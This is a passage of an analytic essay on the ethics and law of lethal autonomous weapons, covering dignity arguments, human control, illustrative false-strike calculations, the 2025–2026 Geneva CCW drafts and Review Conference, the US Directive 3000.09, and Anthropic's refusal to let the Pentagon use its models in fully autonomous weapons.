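Heyns's point about mercy is more persuasive. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, caught up with a crippled American bomber. He could have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety. A person can decide that a killing would be lawful but wrong, and hold back. Engineers could program a weapon to spare crippled bombers, but only if they had thought of the case beforehand.

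Artillery and bombs dropped from a height also leave little room for mercy. Heyns admits that people under attack often have no real chance to appeal to anyone's humanity, but replies that autonomous weapons would remove even the hope of doing so. *Robots and respect* points out that an officer who launches a cruise missile at map coordinates rarely knows whom it will kill, and that a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the users of these weapons can still respect their victims as human beings, it is not clear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon could not.

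People who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity face a difficult choice about what dignity requires. If it requires someone to consider each victim as an individual, much ordinary shelling violates it too. If it requires only that a person judge the attack necessary at that time and place, ordinary shelling can meet the requirement, but so can some attacks by autonomous weapons.

Mines are a poor precedent for defending autonomous weapons, because many people condemn mines too. The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, objects to both. The Catholic news service LiCAS News quotes its representative criticizing mines, which anyone can set off by accident, and extending the objection to all weapons without proper human control.

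### Wrong whatever the results

In a statement in Geneva, the Holy See (2024) quoted Pope Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that Pope Leo has since taken the same position. His reason, quoted in the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, is that moral judgment involves conscience and "cannot be reduced to calculation". Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports a Vatican representative's further argument that the burden of responsibility disappears along with human judgment, which makes wars easier to start.

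Philosophers call an act *malum in se* if it is evil in itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute the view that machine killing is *malum in se* to the Holy See and to Wendell Wallach, who writes on machine ethics. This claim is stronger than the right-reasons argument, whose defenders allowed that saving lives might outweigh their objection.

Rejecting machine killing whatever the results could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 bystanders in capturing a town, and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Anyone who holds this view must send the soldiers. Heyns accepts that consequence, and points out that people also reject torture even where it might save lives. The comparison shows that some acts can be wrong despite good results, but showing that machine killing is one of them takes a separate argument.

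Sparrow bases an argument against robots that kill on shared attitudes. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt, and surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that kill. *Robots and respect* concludes that this is enough to justify working for a treaty that treats the weapons as evil in themselves, but concedes that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like. If people became used to such weapons, the argument could lose its force.

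Zárdai (2023) argues in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that no future improvement would make it acceptable to build such machines. A machine without capacities like ours cannot make moral judgments, so nobody should let it choose whom to kill. A machine with those capacities would matter morally, and it would be cruel to create one just to send it to war. The first claim is the weak point, because a munition that recognises a type of target chosen by an officer may not need to make a moral judgment.

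### People as sensor data

Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets because their algorithms "reduce people to data points". A drone pilot may also see a target only as a pale shape on a thermal camera, and an artillery officer may have only coordinates. But the pilot, unlike the weapon, knows the shape is a person and can wonder what that person is doing there. If she approves a strike after looking at a file for twenty seconds, she is hardly using that ability, so the objection also applies to some killing by people.

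The three objections mostly don't apply to weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because a missile has nobody inside whose life or dignity is at stake. This holds only when the weapon classifies its target correctly. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook aircraft for missiles and killed their crews. Weapons that target vehicles are a harder case. A weapon may reliably tell a tank from civilian cars, but a tank usually has a crew. A treaty that banned only anti-personnel systems would let a machine kill the crew by targeting the tank. Someone who thinks the crew's dignity is at stake has no obvious reason to accept that.

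### Deciding on a type or on a person

Arkin and Heyns mean different things by the decision to kill. Arkin calls a weapon autonomous if it can designate and engage a target without further human intervention "after having been tasked to do so", so a person has already decided what to send it after. Heyns is concerned with who determines whom to use force against, and when. If a commander orders a weapon to destroy any enemy tank in a valley, the commander has chosen a type of target, but the machine determines whether and when to attack a particular tank and the people in it.

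| Weapon | What a person decides beforehand | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | To destroy any missile approaching the ship | Which objects are missiles |
| Loitering munition | To destroy enemy radars in one area today | Which radar and when, and so which operators may die |
| Small robot sent into a building | To kill one particular commander there, now | Which person in the building is the commander |
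| Drone sent over a district | To kill anyone who fits a description of a fighter | Who fits it, and so who dies |

If choosing the type of target counts as the decision to kill, a person made that decision in every row of the table, and Pope Francis's rule forbids none of these weapons. If the decision to kill means choosing to kill a particular person at a particular moment, the machine makes it in the district case and arguably in the radar case. But by that definition, an artillery officer who shells a trench does not decide to kill any particular soldier either.

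A reviewer can examine how much the human decision leaves to the machine. In the building, the machine only has to recognise someone a person has already chosen, whereas over the district its classification determines who is killed. One way to measure how much is left to the machine is to show commanders recordings of simulated attacks that fitted their orders and ask which they would have called off. If they would have stopped 8 out of 100, their orders left out something they cared about, perhaps that a man was carrying his rifle to a place where fighters were handing in their weapons.

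Even if the commanders would have stopped none of the attacks, Asaro would still object, because he wants a human to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Heyns asks for somewhat less. Someone must consider whether force is necessary in the particular case, but need not approve every shot. In his example of the building, he thinks the robot could be under meaningful human control, since a person has identified the target, the space is confined and the strike comes soon after launch. He would still consider giving up such a robot if armies were likely to misuse it where human control was weaker. He reasons the same way about anti-personnel mines. An army might conceivably use them lawfully in one place, but he thinks they are too open to abuse to allow anywhere.

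## Keeping an autonomous weapon under human control

A commander has two ways to control a weapon that selects its own targets. Before launch, she can restrict what kinds of target it attacks, where, and for how long, and after launch she may be able to stop it. If the weapon flies beyond radio range, or strikes within seconds of finding a target, nearly all of her control comes from the restrictions set before launch.

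### Limits before launch

Commanders can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, meaning separate attacks.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects are military only while soldiers use them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military object even if its crew surrenders.

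Limits on area and duration reduce the number of people and vehicles the weapon could mistake for its target. They also help the commander's information stay accurate while the weapon is active. She may know that a stretch of desert will be empty for the next ten minutes, but not whether it will be empty for the next six hours. A cap on engagements limits how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake, though it does not make the first mistake less likely.

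The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that a commander's legal duty to verify what she attacks concerns the specific person or object, so choosing a type of target doesn't complete it. Rules that the ICRC drafted in 1958 required a target both to belong to a category of recognised military importance and to be "duly identified", and Norway's military manual tells planners to locate "the right person". A commander who picks the target herself can finish verifying it before launch, but if the weapon picks it, she can settle only the category in advance. Tight limits make it more likely that the weapon will find a lawful target, but at launch nobody has identified the specific person or object it will attack.

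### A munition over a road

The figures in this example are illustrative. An officer launches a loitering munition to find a missile launcher mounted on a lorry. Each hour, 20 civilian vehicles that look similar drive through the search area, and the munition wrongly matches 2% of such vehicles to its target description. If v is the number of similar vehicles an hour, t the search time in hours and f the false-match rate, then

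expected wrongful matches = v × t × f.

In 30 minutes, ten of these vehicles pass, and the expected number of wrongful matches is 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the officer limits the search to five minutes, the expected number falls to 0.033 and the chance to about 3%.

The five-minute limit also gives the munition less time to find the launcher. If one launcher an hour passed on average, at unpredictable times, and the munition recognised 90% of them, it would make 0.9 correct matches and 0.4 wrongful ones an hour. About 31% of its matches would be wrong however long it searched, so the limit would reduce correct and wrongful strikes in the same proportion.

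A short search is most useful when somebody has fresh information about the target, so the officer can improve the ratio by choosing which five minutes to search. If a scout has just seen a launcher enter the area, the expected numbers are 0.9 correct matches and 0.033 wrong ones, so fewer than 4% of matches would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If ten identical aid lorries drive past in a convoy, a munition that mistakes one for a launcher would probably mistake the others too. Each munition can hit only one lorry, but ten launched together might destroy the whole convoy. The officer could prevent this by releasing the munitions one at a time and checking the result of each strike.

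A reviewer should also find out where the 2% came from. Tests in clear weather may give a figure that is too low for dust or rain. If the enemy starts disguising launchers as aid lorries and engineers loosen the target description in response, the false-match rate will rise.

### Stopping it after launch

A wrongful strike can be stopped only if someone notices the mistake, the radio link works, and the munition can still turn away. Suppose the officer watches the munition's video. The link works 90% of the time, and when it does, she recognises half of the wrongful matches early enough to call off the attack. She would prevent 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the wrongful strikes.

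| Arrangement | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, no way to stop it | 0.2 | 18% |
| 30 minutes, with the officer watching | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5 minutes, no way to stop it | 0.033 | 3% |
| 5 minutes, with the officer watching | 0.018 | 2% |

With these figures, the shorter search prevents more wrongful strikes than the supervisor does. A supervisor who caught nearly every mistake over a reliable link would prevent more than the shorter search, but enemies jam radio links, and supervisors are prone to automation bias.

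Designers can also make the weapon stop itself, for example with a timer that disables the warhead after 30 minutes. A timer works without a radio link, but it cannot correct a mistake made before it runs out. Reviewers should ask what the weapon does when it loses its link. It might keep searching, fly home or crash, and each endangers different people.

### Autonomous weapons on the battlefield

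Weapons that shoot down missiles have fired automatically for decades, with fatal mistakes such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. There is much less evidence about weapons that hunt for people or vehicles. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances, but nobody has yet deployed them widely.

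The best-known case comes from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drone's users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone while choosing its own target. The manufacturer has said that an operator must give the command to attack.

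Cases like this are hard to settle because the same drone can often work with or without an operator, and its wreckage looks the same either way. An investigator would need records from the drone or its control station to find out who or what selected the target.

In Ukraine, some drones have software that follows a target for the last part of the flight, after jamming has cut the pilot's link. The pilot has already chosen the target, so the software only has to track it. If an engineer changed the software so that the drone could also look for its own targets, the human role would be quite different, although the drone might look the same from outside.

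### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States have tried to turn limits of this kind into common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) met in Geneva under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and worked on a draft that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts, and the group had agreed on its wording only provisionally.

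The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition applies even if an operator has set the parameters of the weapon's targets, or if people use the weapon only to injure or to destroy objects. Because the definition depends on what the weapon can do, it could cover a Patriot battery even when the crew has chosen the semi-automatic mode. The draft allows states to exclude certain types of system later.

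**Existing law.** The second part confirms that international humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons and binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

The third part bans the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate, or that otherwise cannot comply with the law. It also bans using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, although they may keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

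One of the bans forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. The officer with the munition can anticipate its effects if she has a tested false-match rate and a recent count of the traffic, and she can limit them by shortening the search. If she has no idea how many lorries use the road, the ban would probably rule out the launch, however good the munition is.

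But the clause sets no threshold, so one army might accept an 18% risk and another reject a 3% risk. It also leaves open how precisely users must anticipate the effects. The officer can estimate how many wrongful matches to expect, but she can't predict which lorry the munition would hit. The clause would ban almost every weapon that selects its own targets if it required her to foresee each strike, but far fewer if a rough estimate for the whole mission were enough.

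**Human judgement and control.** The same part of the draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it by measures that include the following:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
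- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
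- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The limit on learning deals with part of Matthias's problem, since a test result such as the 2% false-match rate may no longer be accurate once a munition has changed its own target description. The measure on deactivation is worded with "and/or", so a munition with a self-destruct timer but no radio link could satisfy it. Read literally, the last measure allows only objects as targets, which rules out using these weapons against people.

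None of the measures requires an operator to approve each target or to watch the weapon. Several help the weapon meet the tracking condition by limiting it to tasks and places where it can respond to the relevant facts. A chain of command helps less to meet the tracing condition, because an officer can be formally responsible for a weapon she does not understand.

**Preparation and responsibility.** The fourth part fills some of that gap. States should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and take steps against biased data and automation bias. They should also review whether each weapon is lawful, and repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. The last part states that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. States must ensure individual accountability and have effective ways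 of investigating incidents, and they should provide interfaces that people can understand.

Many of the practical requirements are worded only as things states "should" do, so a state could accept the bans but treat the perimeter, the deactivation switch and the realistic tests as advice.

### The text adopted on 4 September 2026

The chair circulated a draft report in July 2026, and the experts began their last session on 31 August. They adopted the report by consensus, officially on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch notes that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch also says that the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on weakening the report.

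| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Included | Cut |
| Design and development | Included | Included | Cut |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | Included | Included | Cut |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Cut | Absent |
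| International law beyond the law of war | Included | Included | Cut |

The references to predictability and traceability appeared and were removed within a few months. The ICRC explained that, in the July draft, they helped put into practice the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows that the chair was still trying to keep them the day before the group adopted its report. Some delegations had objected that the words were not agreed terms in the law of war and that states interpreted them differently, so he had added an explanation of what they meant in this context.

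States dropped the requirements for predictability and traceability. In the officer's case, predictability means that she can rely on the 2% figure in the place where she is about to use the munition, and traceability means that an investigator can later find out why it matched an aid lorry to its target description. The adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, as the chair later described it, and still bans weapons that cannot comply with the law. A careful army would probably test for predictability anyway, but a careless one could now point out that states had discussed the requirement and dropped it.

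The chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had. He suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations.

Removing the references to other international law matters most outside war. The ICRC expects that armies and police forces would be tempted to use anti-personnel autonomous weapons for law enforcement, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. The law of war, which lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of their status, would give protesters little protection.

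France and Panama raised other gaps in the week after the experts adopted the report, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. France said that several subjects needed more work, including the review of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement and control. The chair said that the text did specify how people exercise control, and called the agreement a "monumental result".

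On 1 September, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Afterwards the chair and the American delegate both changed the word order, speaking of "control and human judgment". A lawyer could argue that this wording lets software supply some of the control as long as a person supplies the judgment.

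### A category or a chosen group

The definition remained and became more detailed. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. A maker therefore cannot avoid the definition by arguing that it designed the weapon for another purpose.

He also explained the expression "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack pick out a group, such as a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets. If they name only a category and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon falls within the definition.

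A munition that searches a valley for any enemy radar is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon system. A munition that an officer sends against a formation of ten tanks she has identified may not be, even if it chooses which tank to hit. This distinction is sensible because a person has selected that group of tanks. It works less well if the formation breaks up and some crews surrender before the munition arrives. The officer's choice would then be out of date, and the rules for autonomous weapons might not apply.

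### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also said that such weapons could greatly reduce the harm their use causes.

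The United States praised the adopted text and asked for more work on how existing rules apply. This work would include several years of meetings, smaller groups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty at the November conference.

A few hours before the group adopted the text, Turkey put on record the narrowest reading of it. It said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon. Turkey reads "must" in the text as a reminder of duties a state already has. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. It also denied that the group's work was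 a step towards a binding treaty.

If Turkey is right, the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives officers no new duties. Supporters of a treaty largely agree that the current text adds none, which is why they want to negotiate a new one.

There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, because its rules are general enough to cover munitions invented after states agreed on them. An officer who launched such a munition into heavy civilian traffic without estimating the risk would probably break the rule on precautions. A fixed rule can also forbid uses that don't endanger civilians. For example, the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature would forbid attacking an ordinary lorry that soldiers had taken over, even in an empty desert.

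However, general rules leave each army to judge its own weapons. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. Fixed limits on duration or type of target are easier to check than a commander's opinion that a risk is acceptable. In the September debate, recorded in a separate United Nations transcript, another delegate argued that states need the concept of human control to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon.

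The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which goes further than any of the Geneva drafts. The ICRC's proposed clause would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that other armed groups would acquire, modify and misuse the weapons.

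Someone who rejects the dignity argument could still accept this one, but it depends on what machines can recognise. If a weapon became very good at recognising surrender, the ICRC would have to rely more on its worry about misuse, which better sensors would not remove. The proposed ban would also cover a weapon sent to kill one particular commander in one building, although Heyns thought such a weapon could be under meaningful human control.

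Both organisations were willing to compromise for the time being. In August the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations even without the ban. On 1 September Human Rights Watch said that such changes could wait until negotiations began.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew during the autumn. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. During the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. This last figure covers a looser commitment, so it is not directly comparable with the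 first two.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but warned against moving the subject to another forum where the major military powers might be absent. India preferred to continue discussions and have states report how they were applying the agreed elements. Panama doubted that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate was worth the cost, and suggested limiting any such meetings to five days.

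The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Reuters lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the states that opposed binding rules. The parties instead gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding agreement. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road".

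The new mandate is stronger than the previous one in that the experts now have to work on the instrument itself, whereas from 2024 to 2026 they had to formulate "elements of an instrument". But the consensus rule still applies, so any state that opposes a binding protocol in 2028 can block it. States that want one could negotiate outside the Convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. They might finish sooner, but the treaty would not bind countries that did not join, which could include the main producers of the weapons.

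The adopted elements will not be binding until 2028 at the earliest. A reviewer can still use the fuller earlier drafts as a checklist, since an army can voluntarily adopt measures from them, such as setting a perimeter (December draft) or testing predictability (July draft).

### The American directive

Individual states can also bind their own forces. The United States does so through Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, uses the current edition, dated 25 January 2023. This edition keeps the 2012 standard of "appropriate" human judgment and still does not require a human to approve each target.

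The directive is more specific about procedure than the Geneva texts. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating it.

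| Question | Geneva draft, December 2025 | US directive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the weapon? | Each state decides | Senior Pentagon officials, with exceptions |
| Must limits cover time and area? | They should | Yes, in line with the commander's intentions |
| Are people protected as targets? | The weapon should attack only military objects | No special rule |
| What happens if the weapon exceeds its limits? | No specific rule, but it should be possible to stop it in time or it should stop itself | It must stop or ask an operator |
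| Is it binding? | No | Within the department, which can change it |

On paper, the United States already requires much of what the December draft only recommends. It also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability, two of the words that disappeared from the Geneva text. But other countries cannot hold the Pentagon to its own directive. The department can rewrite it, and its deputy head can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

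For the munition over the road, the directive would require a tested false-match rate and a search that ends when the officer intends, but it would give her no standard for judging whether 30 minutes is too long.

### A supplier's limits

A company that supplies the software may also set limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

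The two sides disagreed partly about who should decide whether a model is reliable enough. The supplier usually knows more about how its model fails, but the military knows the mission and has to answer for the attack. A private company's veto is also a weak form of public control, since the Pentagon can use another supplier with fewer objections. But a commander who lacks the supplier's knowledge of the model cannot easily meet the tracing condition. At a minimum, the supplier could share its test results for the particular task, including the false-match rate, before anyone decides how long the weapon may search.
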